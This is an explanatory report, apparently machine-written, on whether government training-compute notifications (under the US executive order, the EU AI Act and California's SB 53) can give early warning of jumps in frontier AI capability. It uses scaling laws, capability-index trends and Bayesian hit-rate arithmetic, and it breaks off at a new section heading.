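# Training-compute notification as an early warning of jumps in frontier AI capability

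## Training compute and the notices governments have asked for

A training-compute notification, or compute notice, is an AI developer's message to a government that a training run has passed, or will probably pass, a set amount of computation, called the compute threshold. The United States was the first to require these notices, in October 2023, but dropped the requirement in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also requires them. Compute notices are appealing partly because they might give governments early warning. Developers have generally obtained more capable models by using more computation to train them, so a government that learns of an unusually large run early enough might prepare for the model before it exists.

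### Counting a training run

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer combines with an input text to predict how the text continues. Training uses arithmetic to adjust these numbers so that the predictions improve. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Training compute is the total number of these operations in a training run.

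This total differs from a chip's speed, which engineers measure in FLOP per second. The law review article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens compute to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an Nvidia A100, which has a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP if it runs for a week.

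The first stage of training, and usually the longest, is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. Post-training covers everything afterwards. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta post-trained its Llama 3 models in several rounds, using sample answers and human preferences between answers. Those rounds turned a text predictor into an assistant, taught it to use tools and improved its coding and reasoning. Published compute figures usually cover only the final pretraining run, not trial runs or post-training, though some rules count more than that run.

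Outsiders can estimate the compute of pretraining from two numbers:

C = 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gets the 6 by counting operations. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2N operations in total. Working out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, or 4N. Together these make about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for the whole run. The formula ignores the work of relating each token to the others in the same passage, which is a small share of the total unless the passages are very long relative to the model's size.

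Meta's largest Llama 3 model, Llama 3.1 405B, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the figure Meta published. Running at top speed, 10,000 A100 chips would take about 20 weeks to do this much computation. Real runs take longer because no chip runs at top speed throughout.

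In a mixture-of-experts model, only part of the network works on any given token, so N counts only the active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists the model Trinity Large with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. With 17 trillion tokens, its training compute comes to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters in the formula would give about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is thirty times too high and would wrongly place the model above the European threshold.

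| Model or threshold | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Trinity Large | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| EU AI Act threshold | | | 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Threshold of the 2023 US order and of California's SB 53 | | | 10^26 |

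The GPT-3 figures come from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), and those for Trinity Large and Qwen3-8B come from *UberWeb*. A model's size alone is a poor guide to its training compute. Qwen3-8B has less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters, but training it took about five times as much compute because its developers used 120 times as much text.

### The American order and the proposed quarterly notice

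President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models" (Federal Register, 2023). The order defined these as broadly trained models, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. Nobody can test an untrained model against this definition. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the order used a threshold of 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

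Companies above the threshold had to report their ongoing and planned training, the security measures around it, who held the finished model's parameters, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. A separate rule required anyone who owned or acquired a very large computing cluster, defined as one with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre, to report it. Running at its theoretical maximum, a cluster of that capacity would reach the training threshold of 10^26 operations in a little under twelve days. The government would therefore have known where the machines capable of a reportable run were, whether or not anyone had announced one.

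The Commerce Department first gathered this information by sending selected companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. In September 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024). Every company conducting a training run above 10^26 operations, or planning one within six months, would have to notify the bureau by email on fixed dates in January, April, July and October. The notice due on 15 April, for instance, would cover all activity planned until 15 October. The bureau would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. After its last reportable activity, a company would have to confirm for seven further quarters that it had nothing to report.

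The part about planned activity could have made the system forward-looking. If a company planned a run well ahead, the bureau would receive the first notice three to six months before the start. If the company decided in late April to begin in May, the bureau would not learn of the run until 15 July, when it might have been under way for more than two months. The proposal did not require companies to notify the bureau between the quarterly reporting dates.

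The initial email only had to identify the planned activity. Follow-up questions would cover security, possession of the parameters, test results and "other information" bearing on safety or national security. The bureau could perhaps have used that last category to ask what a company expected its next model to do, but the proposal did not list such a forecast among the required topics. Much of the proposal's justification concerned the defence industry rather than early warning. The government wanted to know whether American companies were building models that military suppliers could use, whether those models were reliable and secure, and whether it needed to stimulate their development. Officials also wanted to know about dangerous capabilities so that they could prepare for foreign adversaries and non-state actors using them.

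The bureau estimated that between zero and fifteen companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters and would have had to report. It noted that the threshold for models exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". In 2024, the 10^26 threshold would therefore have applied to the next generation of models, but to few if any existing ones.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on taking office in January 2025, including the instruction that the Commerce proposal was meant to carry out.

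### The European notice

The European Union set its threshold ten times lower than the American one. As Heim and Koessler explain, Article 51(2) of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and Article 52(1) requires the provider to notify the European Commission. The provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. A training run on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B is covered by the European rule but would have been too small for the American one. One of the Act's recitals counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data towards the total, in addition to pretraining.

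### Thresholds that only fix whom a law covers

Legislators can also use a compute threshold to define which companies or models a law applies to, and then ask those companies for something other than a notice. According to the law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule used a compute threshold to decide which models' parameters came under export restrictions.

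California's SB 53 is the clearest case. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill as it stood in September 2025, a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broadly capable model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenues above $500 million in the preceding year. Large developers must publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. All frontier developers must publish a short transparency report with each release, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

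None of these duties requires a developer to report that it has started a large training run. The law covers a company as soon as it starts such a run, but the public documents about the model are due only at or before its release. The closest thing to advance notice is a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from a large developer's internal use of its models. Large developers send these summaries to the Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Officials could learn about an unreleased model this way, but by then the company would usually have trained it and started using it internally.

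New York and Illinois have joined California as the only states with laws on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). It describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### The federal position in December 2026

As of December 2026, no general federal rule requires American developers to report a training run because of its size. The main federal instrument is a voluntary framework, which Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed agencies to design in June. Under the framework, developers can ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model", and can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director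 of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of hacking ability. The order contains no compute figure and states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final, but had not disclosed the document, the testing metrics or a starting date, according to Wang (2026), *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the text was still unpublished on 10 September. The administration has since declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore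 cannot tell whether participating companies have promised to disclose anything about training runs. In Congress, a bipartisan discussion draft of June 2026 would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily override certain state laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

### Why legislators chose compute

Compute appealed to legislators first because it is a number. Officials who disagree about whether a model is dangerous can still agree roughly on how many operations its training took. They can't agree exactly because no standard method of counting exists, as Heim and Koessler concede. Heim and Koessler consider the exact method unimportant while the compute of the largest runs grows about fourfold a year, but it can matter a good deal for a run close to the threshold. The Commerce proposal specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations,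 the same convention that underlies the 6 in C = 6ND. A company that counted the pair as one operation would report half the compute, which would put a run of 1.6 × 10^26 operations below the threshold.

Developers can also estimate training compute before a run starts, because they must first decide how many parameters to train on how much text, and secure the chips to do it. Meta's researchers describe the size of Llama 3.1 405B as approximately the best for their training budget, which means they took the budget into account when designing the model. Rules can therefore require developers to report compute before there is a model to test.

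Outsiders can also check the compute figure. Instead of using parameters and tokens, they can multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time, allowing for idle time. A company that rents out computing power knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, so it can confirm a declared figure without seeing the model or its data. Executive Order 14110 made some use of this by directing the Commerce Department to propose rules under which American cloud providers would report large training runs by their foreign customers, so that information would come from the owners of the machines as well as from developers.

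A high compute threshold also appealed because of cost, particularly to legislators worried about burdening universities and small companies. Compute on this scale costs at least millions of dollars, so the threshold excludes nearly everyone without a list of exemptions.

Even advocates of using training compute claim only a rough connection between it and what a model can do. Heim and Koessler call it "an imperfect proxy for risk" and recommend it as an initial filter to pick out the models that regulators should then examine by other means. They favor it largely because, among the measures they compare, it is the one that a regulator can obtain cheaply before the model is trained. Tests of a model's abilities are better evidence of its dangers, but they require a trained model, and the number of users becomes known only after release.

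## What a notice would have to do to count as a warning

### Selecting models and predicting jumps

Heim and Koessler base their case for using compute as an initial filter on a chain of correlations. More training compute tends to lower a model's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to carry more risk because people can misuse them for more purposes and more people come to rely on them. These correlations are imperfect, so Heim and Koessler think regulators should generally wait for test results before deciding which further safeguards to require. The AI Act partly follows this approach by letting a provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP try to show the European Commission that the model poses no systemic risk.

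A filter of this kind works if few dangerous models fall below the threshold and if examining the harmless ones above it takes few resources. Regulators don't need to know in advance what a particular model will be able to do. One reason Heim and Koessler give for the filter is that a model larger than any before it may have dangerous abilities that are hard to predict, so they think governments should look at it.

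To count as an early warning, a notice must give officials who want to prepare hospitals or power companies for a new kind of cyberattack reason to think that a sudden rise in capability has become more likely. Suppose ten companies each train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP in the same year, and all ten models turn out about as capable as recent progress suggested. A threshold of 10^26 has then worked well as a filter, since all ten are among the strongest models in the world and deserve testing. But all ten notices would have been false alarms if officials had treated them as forecasts of a sudden change.

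Heim and Koessler do not make this stronger claim. They consider forecasts of model capabilities "likely still highly unreliable", since forecasters disagree so much. Belfield (2024) comes closer in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Belfield argues that governments often learn what a model can do only after a company has trained or even released it, and by then someone may have misused or stolen it. Belfield would have companies notify the government before a frontier training run and, eventually, submit a risk assessment that includes evidence about the capabilities they expect. Belfield explicitly assumes that performance will keep rising reliably with compute and data, and accepts that the case for the proposal would be much weaker if this stopped being true or if better algorithms greatly reduced the need for compute.

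### What counts as a capability jump

A capability jump is a rise in what the best models can do that is clearly larger than the recent trend predicts. To identify one, officials need a scale for scoring models, a trend line and a rule for how far above the line a score must be to count as a jump.

One suitable scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI calculates from results on 41 benchmarks, or standard tests. Many models have results on several of the same tests, so Epoch AI can estimate how hard each test is and give higher scores to models that do well on the harder ones. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

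Epoch AI estimates the trend by fitting a straight line to the scores of models that set a new record on release from September 2024 onwards, the month OpenAI released the first "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. The line rises by 14 points a year. Epoch AI also calculates a 90% prediction interval, the range in which the next record-setting model should fall nine times out of ten if the trend continues. The interval accounts for the usual scatter of models around the line and for uncertainty about the scores, which the group estimates by refitting the line to 500 resampled versions of the data. For 12 November 2026, the line is at 168.0 and the interval runs from 164.5 to 174.1.

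A workable rule is to call a model a jump if it scores above the top of the interval for its release date, with the trend fitted only to earlier models. A model released on 12 November 2026 would have needed more than 174 points. About one record-setting model in twenty should exceed the interval by chance. Thirteen models set records in the 21 months that Epoch AI used for its trend line, and at that pace chance alone would produce an apparent jump roughly every three years.

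A model can set a record, and progress can be fast, without a jump in capability. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, its score of 162.5 was the highest in Epoch AI's data, but the trend for that date was 162.0. The record rose by more than 12 points in the ten months between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5, and every record-setting model in that period stayed inside the interval around the trend. (Epoch AI fitted the interval to these same models, so this describes the period and does not test the trend.) Officials could have anticipated most of that rise by extending the trend line, so they would need a notice only for jumps that the trend doesn't predict.

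OpenAI's o1 illustrates a jump. It scored 142.7 on its release in December 2024. Epoch AI's separate trend for models without reasoning rose by only 6 points a year and gives about 134.3 for that week, with the top of the interval at 139.2. The smaller o1-mini had scored 136.6 three months earlier, above that trend but inside its interval. The trend also draws on a few models released after o1, so the comparison is slightly unfair to anyone forecasting at the time.

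Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) distinguishes a one-off rise in performance when reasoning models arrived from the trend that followed, which was roughly two to three times as steep as before. If later models were still measured against the old line, every new record would look like another jump. It makes more sense to count the first models that fall outside the interval as jumps, then fit a new line once there are enough of them and measure later models against the new line. How many are enough is a matter of judgement.

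Officials should choose the shape of the trend before they see a new model, because choosing it afterwards would let them make almost any result look like a jump or like business as usual. Epoch AI compared eight candidate curves by how well each predicted later models from earlier ones. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, did best across three measures: the ECI, a mathematics index and the length of task that models can complete. But several curves that bend upwards also did well, and a model far above a straight line may sit exactly on one of those curves.

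The choice of scale can matter even more. Epoch AI found no acceleration on a fourth measure, built from a coding test called WeirdML V2, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The group had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. But it also notes that the measures that did accelerate focus on programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers and companies have trained their models hardest. Benchmark scores can also rise faster than practical usefulness. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work and that none met its standard for an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores. Conversely, a sharp rise in one dangerous skill, such as hacking, might barely move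 an average over 41 tests, so a government worried about that skill would need a separate scale for it.

### Hits, false alarms and the four premises

The hit rate is the share of capability jumps that came after a notice. When used to judge whether a reporting rule works, it should count only notices about the model that showed the jump. Otherwise a government that received notices every week would have a perfect hit rate, even if none of them were about the models that showed the jumps.

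A false alarm is a notice that is not followed by a jump. The term implies no fault on the company's part, and the notice may still have led regulators to a model worth testing. Officials need to set a deadline for the jump, such as the model's release or one year after the notice, because otherwise they could always say that the jump was still coming. The false-alarm rate is the share of periods without a jump in which a notice arrived.

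Lead time is the time from the notice until the new capability exists or is in use. Notices can have a high hit rate and few false alarms but still give a government too little lead time to act.

For compute notices to do well on all three measures, four premises have to hold:

1. Larger training runs bring larger gains in capability.
2. A jump needs a training run above the threshold.
3. The reported figure covers the compute that produced the capability.
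4. The notice comes before the capability exists or is in use.

If larger runs often produce ordinary models, notices will cause many false alarms. The link between larger runs and jumps in capability has to be fairly strong, because the capability trend already reflects roughly fourfold yearly growth in the compute of the largest runs. A company that trains its next model with four times last year's compute is therefore keeping pace. Officials would have reason to expect a jump only if the run were unusually large even by that standard, or if the gains from compute were uneven. A fixed threshold does not distinguish an unusually large run from the next one in line.

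The second premise concerns the hit rate. Even if every run above the threshold produced a jump, companies might also produce jumps with smaller runs, perhaps by using better algorithms, and the government would receive no notice of those. The third matters because a company can follow the counting rules exactly and still leave out work that made the model more capable. The government would then receive no notice if the counted compute fell below the threshold, or a notice with a misleadingly ordinary number if it didn't. Evidence from scaling research and recent models bears on the first three premises. The fourth depends mostly on how legislators write the rule.

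### When the notice arrives

A company might do a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, spread evenly over 100 days. It could have to notify the government when it plans the run, when the run crosses the threshold, or when the model is finished.

A notice of a planned run gives officials the most time. If it arrived three to six months before the start, as it could have under the Commerce proposal, they would have roughly six to nine months before pretraining ended. They could also ask for stronger protection against theft from the first day of the run. But the company may shrink, postpone or abandon the run, and each cancelled run adds a false alarm. The developer also knows least about the model at this stage.

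The lead time from a notice of a crossing depends on how far the run goes beyond the threshold. If training proceeds at a steady pace, the day of the crossing is the threshold divided by the run's total compute, multiplied by the run's length in days. The 100-day run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP passes the European threshold of 10^25 on day 2 and 10^26 on day 20, with 80 days still to go. A run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP over the same length of time reaches 10^26 on day 83. If the company then took two weeks to report it, the government would hear on day 97, three days before the end of pretraining.

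The AI Act avoids some of this delay. It requires providers to give notice of models that will cross the threshold as well as those that already have, without delay and within two weeks at most. A provider that has budgeted for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP almost certainly knows that it will exceed the threshold of 10^25. The notice could therefore arrive before training begins, but in practice its timing depends on when the provider accepts that its plan is firm enough to report.

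A notice about a finished model arrives after the capability exists, but it may still come weeks or months before public release. It can also include test results, which are much better evidence of a jump than a compute figure is. Whether it counts as a warning depends on the danger officials have in mind. If they fear that members of the public will use the model to plan attacks, the time until release is what matters. The danger of theft by a foreign intelligence service begins earlier, as soon as there are parameters to steal. The risk from internal use falls in between, since a company may use a model for its own research long before selling access to it.

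The end of pretraining only roughly marks when a model gains an ability. A partly trained model may already have some of the ability, and post-training may add the rest. If a company substantially improves a model it reported a year earlier, the notice came long before the improvement, but nobody reading it could have known that the improvement was coming. A long lead time is useful only if the notice gave officials some reason to expect the jump.

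### How much a notice should change expectations

Officials already have some idea of how likely a jump is before any notice arrives. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how far a notice should move that estimate. Let p be the chance of a jump in a given quarter of the year, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate. Then:

Chance of a jump after a notice = hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

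Chance of a jump after silence = (1 − h)p / ((1 − h)p + (1 − f)(1 − p))

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a jump occurs in 20% of quarters. Officials cannot know beforehand which model will produce it, so at the start of each quarter they check whether any company has sent a notice about a model due in the next three months. Suppose also that they have received one in 80% of the quarters with a jump and 10% of those without. Out of 100 quarters, 20 have a jump, and 16 of those have a notice. Of the other 80 quarters, 8 have a notice. A jump therefore occurs in 16 of the 24 quarters with a notice (67%) and in 4 of the 76 without one (about 5%).

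| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Chance of a jump after a notice | Chance of a jump after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 67% | 5% |
| 80% | 60% | 25% | 11% |
| 40% | 10% | 50% | 14% |

If the hit rate stays the same but the false-alarm rate is 60%, a notice raises the chance of a jump only from 20% to 25%. A government that prepared after every notice would do so needlessly three times out of four. With a hit rate of 40% and few false alarms, a notice is still informative, but the absence of one gives little reassurance, because 12 of the 20 jumps come without a notice. If notices are equally common in quarters with and without a jump, whether at 10% or at 99%, the chance of a jump after a notice stays at 20%.

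A notice is also weaker evidence of a jump when jumps are rare. If jumps occurred in only 5% of quarters, even the best combination in the table, a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, would raise the chance of a jump after a notice to only about 30%.

Whether a 67% or 25% chance of a jump is high enough to act on depends on the cost of preparing. If a precaution costs half as much as the harm it would prevent in a jump, it is worth taking when the chance of a jump exceeds 50%, so officials should take it at 67% but not at 25%. If it costs only a tenth as much, it is already worth taking at 20%, the chance before any notice arrives. A notice is useful for a decision only if its arrival or absence moves the chance across the threshold at which the precaution is worth taking.

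### How many notices to expect

The false-alarm rate depends heavily on how many models exceed the threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast this number up to 2028. They projected that the world's total AI compute would grow about fourfold a year, and assumed that 40% of it would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts for the total number of models released by the end of each year, with 90% intervals in brackets.

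| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |

When Kumar and Manning applied their method to the years 2020–2023, the true counts all fell inside its intervals. This was a fairly weak test, since they fitted the method to data that included those years. They also warn that their database leaves out less prominent models, which probably makes the medians too low.

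Subtracting one year's median from the next gives about 17 new models above 10^26 FLOP in 2026, or slightly more than four a quarter, and about 32 above 10^25. If the 17 arrived at random through the year, only about 1.4% of quarters would pass without one. Officials who treated any notice as a warning would be on alert in nearly 99% of quarters, whether or not a jump occurred. The hit rate would be very high, but the notices would not help predict jumps, because the chance of a jump would still be 20% after a notice arrived.

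A single government could receive fewer notices than these counts suggest, because Kumar and Manning include models that companies train and offer only in other countries, such as China, and some that may fall outside the AI Act, such as video generators. It could also receive more, because the Act may cover companies that modify someone else's model, and a rule that applies to planned runs would produce notices about models that are never released to the public. But the conclusion does not depend on an exact count. If only half of the 17 models were subject to a government's rule, a notice would still arrive in about 88% of quarters.

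Officials could instead treat each notice separately and ask how likely that model is to be a jump. A 20% chance of a jump each quarter, with no more than one per quarter, gives an average of 0.8 jumps a year. Even if every jump came from a reported model, only about one in 21 notices in 2026 would precede a jump if the threshold were 10^26, and about one in 40 if it were 10^25. For 2028, the forecasts imply one in 43 at 10^26 and one in 60 at 10^25.

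Raising the threshold to 10^27 FLOP would help for a while, because the median forecast has only two models above that level by the end of 2026, and notices would still be rare enough to attract attention. But the same forecast has 17 new models passing 10^27 in 2028, as many as pass 10^26 in 2026. Even a threshold that moved with the frontier, set at a tenth of the largest run so far, would catch about 15 models a year, enough for a notice in almost every quarter. Officials would receive notices that often whether or not a jump was coming, so they would have to judge its likelihood from what the notices contain.

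## What the size of a training run predicts

A basic compute notice contains little more than a FLOP figure. Officials can use it to forecast a jump in capability only if they can estimate a model's abilities from the size of its training run. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) notes that laws on frontier AI largely rest on the assumption that larger pretraining runs lead to more capable models. Developers can predict pretraining loss from compute very accurately within one family of models, but they are much worse at predicting what a model with a given loss will be able to do.

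### From compute to loss

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how developers calculate the loss. The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss at that step is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to "chocolate". A probability of 100% gives a loss of 0, 50% gives 0.69 and 10% gives 2.30. The pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of these values over text that the model has not seen.

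*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, whose lead author Jared Kaplan later co-founded Anthropic, reported in 2020 that the loss falls along a power law as compute grows:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here L is the loss, C the training compute and C₀ a constant the researchers fitted to their results. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a fall of about 11%. The law cannot hold indefinitely, because the loss would then approach zero, and no model could predict every next word that people write.

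Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) allowed for this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula with three terms:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The first term, 1.69, is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model trained on unlimited text. The second is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having only D tokens of training text. DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. A developer with ten times the compute could increase both parameters and tokens by a factor of 3.16, the square root of ten. The loss would then be 1.69 + 0.056 + 0.118, or about 1.86.

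| Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss | Fall from the row above | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.94 | | 14.4% |
| 5.9 × 10^24 | 1.86 | 3.7% | 15.5% |
| 5.9 × 10^25 | 1.81 | 2.7% | 16.3% |
| 5.9 × 10^26 | 1.78 | 2.0% | 16.9% |

These falls look tiny partly because training can never remove 1.69 of the loss. The removable part shrinks by 29% in the first step. The lower rows are rough, since the largest model used for the fit had only 16 billion parameters. The constants are also uncertain. *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) refitted the formula and got values that make the first fall 2.7% instead of 3.7%.

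The formula also shows why compute alone does not determine the loss. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher took roughly as much compute as Chinchilla, but it had 280 billion parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher, so the poor split raised the loss by nearly four-fifths of the amount that a tenfold increase in compute would have lowered it. Chinchilla answered about 67.5% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, against 60% for Gopher.

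The constants in a scaling law depend on the quality of the training text and the design of the network. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, the AI company Magic reports its models' losses on mathematics problems that it kept out of training. The losses are in bits per byte, which allows comparison between models that divide text into tokens differently. The loss was 0.890 at 10^21 FLOP, 0.770 at 10^22, 0.647 at 10^23 and 0.587 at 10^24. Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a loss of 0.695 on the same problems after about 3 × 10^24 FLOP of training. Magic's 10^23 FLOP model therefore did better with about a thirtieth of the compute, at least on one kind of text that Magic chose. Each developer has its own scaling law, and a regulator who knows only the FLOP figure doesn't know which one to apply.

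### What OpenAI could predict about GPT-4

OpenAI had the advantage of knowing its own scaling law when it predicted GPT-4's final loss. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company trained smaller models by the same methods, each with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It fitted a curve to their losses on its internal code and extended the curve to GPT-4. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the run began, without using partial results, and the forecast was very close to the final loss.

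The company also forecast results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems scored by running the model's code. It extrapolated from models with up to a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the others into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were accurate for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. OpenAI could only do this for problems that the small models sometimes solved. If a small model fails a problem in all of a thousand attempts, its developer can't tell whether the true success rate is one in ten thousand or zero, and so has no trend to extrapolate.

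The GPT-4 Technical Report states that some abilities remained hard to predict. One example was hindsight neglect, a task in which a model must judge whether a bet was sensible from the odds, ignoring whether the person won. Larger models had been getting worse at this task, so extending the trend would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 answered nearly every question correctly.

Meta forecast Llama 3.1 405B's score on a test of school science questions in two steps. Its researchers first predicted how much probability the model would give to correct answers, then converted that into a percentage of correct choices. They extrapolated across four orders of magnitude of compute and only slightly underestimated the score. But *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed published results and found that task performance followed a simple scaling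 trend in only 39% of cases. Small changes to an experiment, such as using different text to measure the loss, could change the trend completely.

A model can also have a lower loss than another model and give fewer right answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that a more confident model can have a lower perplexity without being more accurate. Suppose two models answer two-option questions. The cautious model gives the right answer a probability of 60% on nine questions out of ten and 40% on the tenth, so it is right 90% of the time. The confident model gives the right answer 95% on eight questions and 30% on the other two, so it is right 80% of the time. The average loss is 0.55 for the cautious model and 0.28 for the confident one, so a developer who selected models by loss would keep the less accurate model.

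### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Governments would most want warning of an ability that small models lack and a larger one suddenly has. Wei and colleagues collected examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models improved in the same way at about 10^23 FLOP. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models did no better than guessing, but Google's PaLM did better when trained with about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. If abilities often appear this suddenly, it is useful to know that a run will be unusually large, but nobody can tell from smaller models which abilities it will produce.

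Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

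| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Some tests give credit only when every token of an answer is correct. On long answers, a model whose accuracy on single tokens rises steadily from 50% to 70% then seems to learn almost nothing, while a steady rise from 80% to 95% looks like a breakthrough. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored GPT-3 models' arithmetic answers by the number of wrong tokens instead, the sudden jumps became smooth curves. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, more than 92% of the apparent jumps occurred under two all-or-nothing scoring methods. The researchers also found that small models sometimes did better than chance on tests that had seemed too hard for them, once they were asked enough questions to detect rare successes.

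This reply convincingly explains many jumps, but it is of limited use to a government. In practice, the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. A program written to break into a computer usually fails if one essential instruction is wrong, so for a defender the rise from 11% to 60% is real. To get any warning from the smooth underlying curve, someone would have to choose a suitable measure in advance and apply it to smaller models from the same family. A developer could do that, but an official with only a FLOP figure could not.

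Some jumps may also remain when performance is measured differently. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found that performance on several tests stayed at the level of guessing until the pretraining loss fell below a certain point, even with measures that give partial credit. Models of different sizes began to improve at about the same loss, so loss predicted when the ability would appear better than size did. But Du and colleagues located that point by testing models that had already passed it.

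### How much models of equal compute differ

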